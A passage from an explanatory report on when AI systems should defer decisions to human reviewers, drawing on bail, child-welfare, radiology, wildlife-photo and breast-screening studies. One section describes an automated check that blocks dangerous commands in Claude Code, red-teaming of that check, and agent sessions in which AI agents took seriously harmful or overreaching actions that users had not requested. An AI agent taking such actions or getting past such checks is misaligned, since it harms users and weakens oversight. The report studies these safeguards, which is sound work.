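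This evidence is weaker than the bail study's. The data didn't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned down an offer would wrongly appear to have overridden the test. The managers who overrode more were also not chosen at random. Managers who often overrode the test did worse on average, but some of their individual choices may still have been good.

### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

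The clearest case of people catching a machine's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on its child-welfare hotline decide which calls to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 using government records. Staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the highest-risk cases. The county later discovered that a software fault had been feeding wrong values into the tool, often zeros, so staff saw some wrong scores.

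*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have produced. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher than the displayed one, and about 30% otherwise. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and 15% of the rest, which suggests that staff were right to send the underestimated cases.

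Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool flagged as highest-risk, and 57% of those it flagged only because of the fault. When the displayed score was lower, an overestimate made little difference to their decisions.

Staff probably didn't need to notice that a score was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the correct records themselves, and many had learned to do the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that new staff who have always had a score might not do as well. The results show that people can protect against bad data if they have independent access to the facts. A broken input resembles a broken leg, in that the reviewer has decisive information that the formula lacks. But the study measured staff against the tool's own corrected score, so it doesn't show that they could beat a tool that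 worked properly.

### How a recommendation can shift the blame

An official may also follow or reject a recommendation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In Kentucky, judges setting bail could already hear whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a law recommended release without cash bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. Judges could still require cash bail if they gave a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

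*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) analysed about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Release without cash bail rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from 31%. It barely changed for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some hadn't done before, so part of the increase could reflect new information. Albright estimated that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, she found that the recommendation itself increased release without cash bail by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off. The increase was also about 15 points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk would have been obvious without an algorithm.

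Albright's explanation is that judges could share the blame for a mistake with the legislature once it had recommended release. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistakes are visible only after a lenient decision, because the public hears about a released defendant who commits a crime but never about a detained one who would have behaved well. Fear of visible mistakes might also help explain why federal probation officers almost always raised risk levels.

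The study is stronger evidence that recommendations can change decisions without new information about the defendant than that blame caused the change. Judges may also have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, or preferred not to have to give a reason. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models the effect more generally, treating a recommendation as a default that decision-makers have a disincentive to reject. Whatever the cause, frequent agreement with recommendations is poor evidence that officials find them accurate.

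### Choosing who receives deferred cases

These results may not carry over directly to deferral, because officials choose which recommendations to override, while the system chooses which cases to defer. A judge can override a correct, high-confidence recommendation. A deferral rule based on confidence would send the judge cases where the algorithm has low confidence and fairly weak evidence can improve the decision. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could therefore be well below 90% on deferred cases.

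There is also reason to expect reviewers to do worse than officials who can override any recommendation. Those officials can choose to step in only when they know something special about a case, while reviewers have to decide every case they are sent, including ones they know nothing useful about. Most of the judges in the bail study did badly even though they could choose which recommendations to override.

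The Dane County analysis comes closest to testing a deferral boundary. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best rule for deciding when to follow the PSA and when to leave the decision to the judge. The rule they found followed the PSA only for defendants with fairly high risk scores and a warning flag for violence. On a worst-case estimate, it reduced the error rate by only about 0.4 percentage points compared with leaving every case to the judge.

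The differences in skill between judges probably carry over to deferred cases better than the 90% figure does, since misreading weak evidence is likely to be a problem however a case reaches the reviewer. Seniority and override rates didn't identify the better judges, so an organisation should choose reviewers by their measured results. Assigning deferred cases to reviewers at random would make those results comparable.

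Rating individual decision-makers takes many cases. The 62 judges averaged about 610 cases each, and Angelova and colleagues still couldn't rate them individually with confidence. An insurer's reviewer who decides 50 claims a day would reach 610 in about 12 working days. The insurer could also have a senior colleague check refused claims, whereas a court can't find out how a detained person would have behaved if released.

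Reviewers also need access to the original records, as the Allegheny staff had. If they see only the system's summary of a case, they will see the same wrong data the system used. A deferred case often arrives without a recommendation, so the reviewer takes all the blame for a mistake. If the Kentucky judges are a guide, reviewers in that position will lean towards whichever decision is less likely to be exposed as wrong. An insurer whose managers investigate every mistaken payment but never look at refusals should expect its reviewers to refuse too many claims.

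## Experiments on whether people add value

Records of overrides show what officials did, but often not what would have happened if they had decided differently. In an experiment, researchers can use cases whose answers they already know, control who sees the AI's output, and score the person, the AI and the two together on the same cases. Most experiments, however, test people who receive AI advice, and far fewer test people on cases that an AI has deferred to them.

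### The average result of 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. Many had several versions of the task or several measures of success, which gave 370 comparisons in total.

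Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so the researchers converted every comparison to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = J × (average score of the combination − average score of the better party alone) / s.

Here s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, and J is a correction for small samples (about 0.98 with 20 people in each group). If software alone gets 80% of claims right, staff who see its advice get 78%, and the standard deviation is 8.5 percentage points, then g is 0.98 × (−2 / 8.5), or −0.23.

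Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people and AI was on average slightly worse than using the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination was clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but that figure is probably too high because the researchers found signs that journals favoured studies showing such a gain. They found no such signs for the main result.

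The average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace, since about 98% of the variation between results came from something other than sampling error. Much of the difference depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this reversal with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was equally accurate on two tasks:

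| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People must have used the advice selectively on the bird pictures, because otherwise they couldn't have beaten both baselines. But the reversal also has a simpler cause, which is that people started 18 points behind the AI on hotel reviews. Advice raised their accuracy by 14 points there, compared with only 9 on birds, but this still left them behind the AI, so the hotel reviews count as a loss.

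The same seems to be true of the whole collection. Where the AI was stronger, advice improved people's performance by 0.74 standard deviations but still left them 0.54 behind the AI. The AI's initial lead was therefore very roughly 1.3 standard deviations, and advice closed more than half of that gap. People benefited from advice in both groups, and the main difference was how far they had to catch up.

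Reviewers who are worse than the AI overall may still do better than it on the cases it defers, but the meta-analysis has almost no direct evidence on this. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments fixed in advance which parts of the task the AI and the person would each do. They produced four comparisons with an average g of 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a sizable loss or a large gain. Even these experiments divided tasks into parts, which isn't quite the same as handing over whole cases. Citing −0.23 as evidence against deferral therefore applies a result about advice to a different arrangement.

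### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies in the same meta-analysis. They found that the typical study consisted of one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback in any condition.

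The researchers estimated g separately for conditions with and without feedback, again relative to the better party alone:

| Comparisons included | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Only those where the AI explained its output | −0.31 | 0.30 |

Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse results than the better party achieved alone. With feedback, results tended to be better, but the estimate of 0.30 rests on 24 comparisons and is compatible with no effect. The difference between having and not having feedback is more certain, with a 97% probability that it favours feedback. Across all comparisons, that probability was 84%.

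An explanation may be useful only once people can check it against results. Suppose software recommends refusing some claims because the treatment took place before the policy began, and others because the clinic is unfamiliar. Both reasons sound sensible, but after seeing how 50 such claims turned out, staff might learn that the first is nearly always correct and the second usually isn't.

None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked whether any of the characteristics in the original meta-analysis could explain the pattern, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. In three studies with data on individual cases, they also found that participants gradually learned to follow the AI when it performed better than they did, provided the task gave them informative signals.

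Many reviewers work without this kind of feedback. A claims handler who wrongly pays €60 may never hear about it, and one who wrongly refuses a claim that size will find out only if the customer complains. The studies looked at how people learn when to trust advice. A reviewer who decides a deferred case without advice must instead learn which of her own impressions are reliable. Feedback should help with that too, but the studies didn't test it.

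Years of practice can change how people treat an AI even when feedback is patchy. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned which flags to trust, or they may have stopped checking because of automation bias, and we can't tell which from agreement rates. The study found no change in patient mortality, but mortality is a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy.

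### Why accurate advice didn't help radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how advice can fail. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. The AI, CheXpert, was an image classifier trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, and it gave a probability for each condition.

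The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied two other things independently, which gave four conditions:

| | No AI prediction | AI prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No clinical history | X-ray only | X-ray and AI |
| Clinical history | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and AI |

The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. Every radiologist worked in all four conditions, and the order varied. Most read each patient's X-ray only once. Another 33 read each X-ray in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. A further 35 read each X-ray first without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings let the researchers see how a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray changed.

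Five experienced chest specialists supplied the right answers. The researchers averaged their probabilities and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%. Accuracy therefore means agreement with this panel, though the main results also held under several other definitions.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Seeing its predictions moved their probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average distance from the right answer by 4%, a modest gain which shows that they could use information the AI lacked.

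The average combined two opposite effects. The AI's prediction made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when the AI was uncertain. The second effect matters more for deferral, because a confidence threshold sends people the cases on which the AI is uncertain.

#### Counting the same evidence twice

More information shouldn't make a rational person less accurate on average, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake. They modelled how a radiologist's opinion changes after seeing the AI's prediction:

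log(odds after) = b × log(L) + d × log(odds before).

L is the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how much more likely the AI would be to give this prediction if the patient had the condition than if the patient didn't. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have b = 1 and d = 1, and would calculate L after allowing for what she had already seen in the X-ray.

The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, with b at about 0.26 and d at 0.88. They also mistakenly treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had examined.

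If the radiologist makes only the first mistake, she moves her assessment in the right direction but not far enough, and still does at least as well as she would without the AI. The second mistake can lead her to move it in the wrong direction.

Suppose that 15% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 50%, and the AI then gives 30%. Considered alone, the AI's figure looks like evidence of disease because it is twice the usual rate. L is (30/70) / (15/85), or about 2.4, and with b at 0.26 her estimate rises to 56%. But the AI's figure also reflects the shadow she saw. Among images that she would put at 50%, perhaps the AI usually gives 60% to patients who have the condition and 30% to those who don't. In that case 30% is evidence against disease, and her estimate should have fallen below 50%.

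The radiologists' actual estimates followed this pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, their own probabilities rose on average, although the correct calculation would have lowered them.

The mistakes people make probably depend on the work. Alex Moehring, who helped run both the radiology and fact-checking experiments, compares their participants in an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*. The fact-checkers mainly overestimated the quality of their own information, while the radiologists judged theirs realistically but neglected the AI's. Training that makes people less confident might therefore help the fact-checkers but do little for the radiologists. Moehring also suggests training AI tools to concentrate on what people overlook, which would reduce the overlap.

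#### Giving each case to one party

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case. The options were the AI, a radiologist without the AI's prediction, and a radiologist with it. For every level of the AI's prediction, they chose the option with the lowest value of

m × V + C,

where V is the expected harm from wrong decisions, measured in missed diagnoses, m is the cost of one missed diagnosis in dollars, and C is the cost of the radiologist's time. This is the comparative rule from decision theory with an extra option. The values of V came from the experiment, so they included the radiologists' mistakes in using the AI.

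For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or the radiologist alone. Showing the radiologist the AI's prediction was rarely best, but it would have been best for many more patients if radiologists had combined the evidence correctly. The case for giving each decision to either the AI or a person alone therefore rests on people's mistakes in combining evidence, which training or better design might reduce.

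The calculation assumes that radiologists would read deferred X-rays as accurately as they read the same X-rays in a mixed set. It also conflicts with two earlier results. Sun and colleagues found the largest gain when the radiologist saw the AI's reading on deferred cases, and the best policy in the fact-checking experiment showed people the AI's probability. It is therefore unclear whether to hide the prediction from reviewers, and each organisation would have to test this on its own cases.

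### People deciding deferred cases

Bondi and colleagues tested the effect of hiding the AI's prediction on deferred cases. In their wildlife experiment, each participant judged 80 deferred photographs, 20 of them with no message. For the other 60, participants learned that the AI had deferred, saw its prediction, or received both.

On average across the conditions, telling people about the deferral raised their accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, while showing them the prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%. Showing the prediction without mentioning the deferral raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the prediction was right. When the prediction was wrong, it lowered accuracy by 8.7 points to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. Bondi and colleagues explain that people already agreed with most of the correct predictions, so showing those could change fewer answers.

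The AI was wrong on half of these photographs by design, but it would have been right on 57.7% of all deferred images. At that rate, the help and harm from showing its predictions would nearly cancel, with a net loss of about 0.7 points. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against showing predictions than it first appears.

Another finding from the same experiment is more worrying for deferral. When people couldn't see the AI's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images the AI had got right but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, so they did no better than a coin flip on the images where their help was most needed.

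The consequences are easy to calculate for yes-or-no decisions. Let p be the AI's accuracy on deferred cases, s the reviewer's accuracy on those the AI would have got right, and f the reviewer's accuracy on those it would have got wrong. Then

gain in accuracy = (1 − p) × f − p × (1 − s).

The first part counts the AI errors the reviewer corrects, and the second counts the new errors the reviewer makes. With p at 57.7%, s at 66.3% and f at 50.5%, reviewers of 1,000 deferred images would correct about 214 errors and make about 194 new ones. The net gain is about 20 correct labels for up to three hours of review.

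Experienced volunteers might do better than these online participants. Bondi and colleagues gave the same test to two people who worked with the photographs professionally. Both were also more accurate when they knew about the deferral, but the other effects differed. The researchers doubt that their exact results would carry over to other tasks. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians did worse than usual after a deferral message, which is a reason to share that doubt.

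### When people have better information

A newer experiment had a much more favourable result for people. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*, asked 800 online participants to assign patients at a fictional hospital to appointments the patients were likely to attend. Each task had 20 patients and ten time slots with two places each.

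In each task, an algorithm made the assignments it was most confident about and deferred the rest, which ranged from five patients to all 20. The participant then had two minutes to fill the remaining places. Everyone did eight tasks with different numbers of deferred patients.

Results improved as the algorithm deferred more patients to the person, up to 18 of the 20. At that point, they were better than when either the algorithm or the person made all the assignments. An organisation that assumed people should handle only a few exceptions would have deferred too few patients.

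The main reason is that the researchers gave people better information than the algorithm had. Participants saw accurate scores for how likely each patient was to attend each slot, while the algorithm used less accurate ones. The screen also showed a running score for the current set of assignments, so participants could improve them before submitting. Few insurance reviewers have either advantage. A matching task may also favour deferral because every assignment the algorithm makes uses up a place that the person might have used better, which doesn't happen when claims are separate.

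The decline after 18 patients could mean that the task had become too large to think through. Some of it may come from the time limit, because the researchers filled any unfinished assignments at random. The best number also depended on the participant's skill:

| Participants, ranked by results | Best number of patients to defer |
|---|---|
| Top 40% | 20 |
| Middle 20% | 15 |
| Bottom 40% | 18 |

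Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the odd-looking last row by noting that the weakest participants did about equally badly whenever they had more than ten patients, so 18 was hardly better than the alternatives. The algorithm alone did slightly worse than even this group, so the experiment can't show what happens when reviewers are weaker than the system.

#### Finding the best number by trial

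The researchers didn't calculate the number 18 from a theory of human attention. They used a standard method for choosing between options with unknown payoffs, called UCB1, and ran it on the recorded results. It works as follows:

1. Try each possible number of deferrals and record the result.
2. Give each number a score equal to its average result so far plus a bonus, √(2 log T / n), where T is the total number of tasks planned and n is how often the method has tried that number.
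3. Use the number with the highest score for the next task, update its average, and repeat.

The bonus is large for numbers the method has rarely tried, so one unlucky result doesn't rule them out. As evidence builds up, the method increasingly uses the number with the best average. Because the options include deferring nothing and deferring everything, the best option can't be worse on average than either.

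An insurer could adapt this method to choose its deferral rate by trying 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% on different days. It would need to find out the right decision for at least a sample of claims, and it should subtract the cost of review from each result. The researchers ran the method for 2,000 tasks to choose one number, so a small organisation with slow feedback could wait a long time for a result.

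### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Approval systems can require far more human decisions than a deferral system would. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, can prompt the user to approve each command before it runs. In auto mode, an automated check instead lets safe commands through and blocks risky ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared human and automated decisions. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it would measure. They worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission request. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

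Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column matters most for deciding whether to keep human approval as a second line of defence. Testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it caught. As with the wildlife photographs, people did worst where the automated system failed. Requiring both the check and the testers to approve every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

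Testers also refused less often as sessions went on, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit is a plausible cause. But if people who approve quickly were also more likely to reach their fiftieth request, some of the drop would be due to a change in who was still being tested.

#### How far the result reaches

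The test environment probably made people less careful, because a mistake couldn't destroy their own work and they were paid to finish a task. Developers responsible for a company's database have more reason to read each request. But users also approve nearly all requests in ordinary use, so the experiment isn't the only cause of the habit.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study measures how well people notice a rare event. It is much weaker evidence of how well they would judge a short list of suspicious commands. In the earlier experiment on permission policies, people let through about 40% of an AI agent's overreaching actions, compared with 86% of the dangerous commands here. The tasks differed, but the gap is a good reason not to treat the 13.6% catch rate as a general measure of human vigilance.

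Anthropic sells the product and had an interest in showing that its new default was safe. The comparison also measures only how many dangerous commands were caught. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands its check would have blocked in this experiment, and a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. The commands tested were also clearly dangerous and should be the easiest to recognise, so the 89% may not hold for ambiguous ones.

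Two other tests in the same article support the same conclusion, though both have weaknesses. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they were doing. In the other test, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, collaborated with Anthropic to attack the check with synthetic examples. The check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

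The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader security claims. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause serious harm, which would limit the damage when either the check or a person misses a command.

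The experiment is strong evidence against asking people to approve everything, but much weaker evidence against deferral, which auto mode itself sometimes uses. After a block, the agent may look for a safer method or ask the user, and after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval. The people who receive those requests see a few commands that the check has already found suspicious, and the experiment didn't measure how well they decide.

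### Which conditions favour a reviewer

Having information the AI lacks is the best supported of the conditions that might make reviewers useful. Clinical history helped radiologists when the AI's prediction didn't, and participants with better scores than the algorithm improved on its assignments. The formula for the gain in accuracy also implies that separate information matters, because a reviewer who sees only what the AI saw is likely to make many of the same mistakes. The wildlife cameras, for example, often take three photographs in a row. If seeing all three raised reviewers' accuracy on the AI's errors from 50.5% to 80%, the net gain per 1,000 deferred images would rise from about 20 to about 144.

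Reviewers' skill also matters, but only their skill on the deferred cases. An organisation that tests reviewers on these cases should record separately how often they correct the system and how often they replace a right answer with a wrong one. A reviewer who rarely changes anything may look accurate only because the system's provisional answers were good.

The evidence for feedback is more tentative because none of the reanalysed studies randomised it. Feedback is still worth providing where the right answer can be found with reasonable effort and expense, especially if reviewers also see the system's explanation. Feedback that arrives months later, or only when a customer complains, could teach reviewers little or mislead them.

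Reviewers also need few enough cases to give each one proper attention. Neither the matching experiment nor the Claude Code study isolates the effect of workload, and the right number varies with the task. Participants could manage eighteen assignments in two minutes when the screen showed accurate scores, but most people approving routine commands missed a single dangerous one. A lower deferral rate gives reviewers more time for each case, but it may leave them with only the cases that neither they nor the AI can decide well. The extra time will help most if they can use it to find information that the AI lacked.

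## Trials of split reading in breast screening

Breast screening programmes have run some of the largest tests of dividing cases between software and people. They suit this purpose because they handle huge numbers of similar cases and later learn which decisions were wrong. A radiologist reads a woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray) and either clears her or recalls her for more tests, which show whether she has cancer. If a radiologist clears a woman who has cancer, the cancer is usually found at her next screening or before it. Doctors call a cancer found between screenings an interval cancer. The selective labels problem is therefore much milder here than in bail decisions.

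Screening also has an established human baseline, because two radiologists read every image in many European programmes. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which reports the German PRAIM study, describes the work as interpreting hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 second readings. This gives a rough idea of how much human review the people running these programmes already consider worthwhile.

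### How MASAI divided the reading

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. The score determined how many radiologists read the images and what they saw:

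| Score | Readers | Shown to the readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | Score |
| 8–9 | One | Score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | Score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| Highest 1% | Two | The same, with a flag and an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

Radiologists read each examination first without the marks and then with them. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so the readers always knew whether they had AI support.

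### What the trial found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's main results. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms among women without cancer was the same in both groups. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76), but the difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The whole range fell below that limit, so the AI-supported procedure passed their safety test, but the trial didn't establish that it prevents interval cancers.

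The increase in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% probably overstates the benefit to patients. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without. The rates of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, imply about 82 more with AI and 93 more without, for totals of about 420 and 355. Random assignment should have produced groups with similar numbers of cancers. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next screening.

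Chance may account for part of that gap. Some of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screening, and finding those early can benefit patients. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and about half of those were of the most aggressive grade. Results from later screening rounds would help show how many of the extra detections mattered.

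The saving in work is clearer. Lång and colleagues reported 44.3% fewer readings with AI in their interim analysis, and the reduction in the full trial was 44.2%, or about 48,000 readings. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, puts a reading at 30 to 60 seconds, so MASAI saved roughly 400 to 800 hours of reading in screening 53,000 women. The Norwegian study concludes that even halving readings would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they also examine women with symptoms and investigate abnormal findings.

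A person still read every image in MASAI, so the trial did not test full automation. It moved human effort away from lower-risk images. A programme that keeps one reader for every image can't cut its readings by much more than half. In the Capital Region of Denmark, where AI has chosen between single and double reading since 2021, about 70% of images get one reader and the workload fell by 33.5%, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose there too, from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, and that false alarms fell. But the Danish figures compare the programme before and after the change, so something else may have contributed.

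MASAI doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work, because the radiologists also received risk scores, marks and an instruction about the highest 1%. Removing the second reader from most images is unlikely to increase cancer detection by itself, so the extra detections probably came from the advice and the instruction. If so, AI advice helped these radiologists more than it helped those in Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment.

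The AI could not safely have taken over every image that had only one reader. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that held in MASAI, between 34 and 44 of the 338 detected cancers had lower scores, and software that cleared images with scores of 1–9 by itself would have missed them. The score boundary for using no reader therefore has to be lower than the one for using a single reader.

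### Letting the AI decide alone

The Spanish AITIC trial, published in March 2026, tested such a boundary with version 1.7 of the same software. Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, explains that the AI strategy classified examinations scoring 1–7, nominally about 70% of the total, as normal with no human reader. Two radiologists with AI support read those scoring 8–10.

In a Dutch strategy published in *Radiology* in 2025, Sarah Verboom and colleagues had an AI model estimate both the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. When the uncertainty was low, the AI alone decided whether to clear or recall the woman. All remaining cases went to two radiologists. This is deferral in the strict sense, and it also automates some recalls, whereas AITIC automated only decisions to clear.

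The researchers applied their strategy to about 41,000 stored examinations from Utrecht, using half to set the thresholds and half to test them. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) gives the results, and those for AITIC come from Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. In each pair of figures below, standard double reading comes first:

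| Design | Readings saved | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI: at least one reader for every image | 44% | 5.0, then 6.4 | 1.9%, then 2.1% |
| AITIC: no reader for scores 1–7 | 64% | 6.3, then 7.3 | 4.8%, then 5.5% |
| Verboom: no reader when the AI is certain | 38% | 6.7, then 6.6 | 2.4% both times |

For AITIC's 31,301 women, the difference is about 31 more cancers detected and 220 more recalls, or seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. That is close to the programme's usual ratio of recalls to cancers, so the extra recalls found cancer about as often as the others. They still take radiologists' time and worry the women recalled, and a count of saved readings includes neither effect.

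*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, from Transpara's maker ScreenPoint Medical, explains that AITIC assessed every examination under both strategies. Two radiologists therefore read even the images that the AI strategy left unread, a safeguard that low-risk patients would not have in a real programme. The comparison is precise because both strategies were applied to the same women, but it can't reveal cancers that both missed, which appear only in later follow-up.

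In the test half, the Dutch strategy needed about 16,000 fewer readings and missed one cancer that screening had originally found, an in situ cancer in a 52-year-old woman. The first radiologist had also considered her images normal, and she was recalled only because the second disagreed and a further review agreed with the second. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result, so more of their cases would go to radiologists. The AI alone would have made 19% of the decisions to recall. Verboom suggests that women may find it more acceptable if a radiologist checks those too.

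#### What the skipped readings were worth

A Norwegian study of 30,724 stored examinations gives another estimate of what radiologists add on low-risk images. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, report that the study's proposed triage would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

In a programme that screens 10,000 women, finds 60 cancers and reads every image twice, the triage would remove 14,000 readings and miss between one and two cancers, or about one for every 8,600 readings removed. Second readings find a cancer about once every 2,300 times, so the removed readings would find cancers just over a quarter as often. At 30 to 60 seconds per reading, radiologists would spend 70 to 145 hours on them for each cancer found. Whether that is too much depends on what else those radiologists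 could do. The comparison is rough because it combines different countries and types of imaging, but it shows why the lowest-risk images are the natural place to stop human review.

A programme also needs a lot of data to show that the images it leaves unread are safe. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, propose an upper limit on the cancer rate among dismissed examinations that holds with 99% confidence. If a sample of n dismissed examinations contains no cancers at all, the limit is approximately

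4.6 / n.

If a sample of 1,000 dismissed examinations contains no cancers, the one-sided 99% upper confidence limit on the cancer rate is 4.6 per 1,000. That is barely lower than the 5.0 per 1,000 found among all women in MASAI's standard group, so the sample provides almost no evidence of safety. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.5 per 1,000 would take about 9,200 dismissed examinations with no cancers.

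Shafie and colleagues' model dismissed far fewer examinations than AITIC did. When they required it to leave 98% of cancers for radiologists, it dismissed 20% of examinations in a Canadian collection and 14% in another. A model trained on the second collection and tested on the first dismissed 13%. These datasets contained few cancers to train on, so commercial software may well do better.

European regulation has already moved ahead of this evidence. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced the first EU certification for software that reports clearly normal screening images without a radiologist. At least one radiologist reads each of the others, and a monitoring system returns a site to full human reading if its results move outside set limits. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the main study behind the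 certification, PRAIM, tested a different arrangement, in which radiologists read the images with AI support and chose when to use it. The AITIC researchers themselves want automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI before any programme leaves images unread, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

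#### CoDoC and what followed

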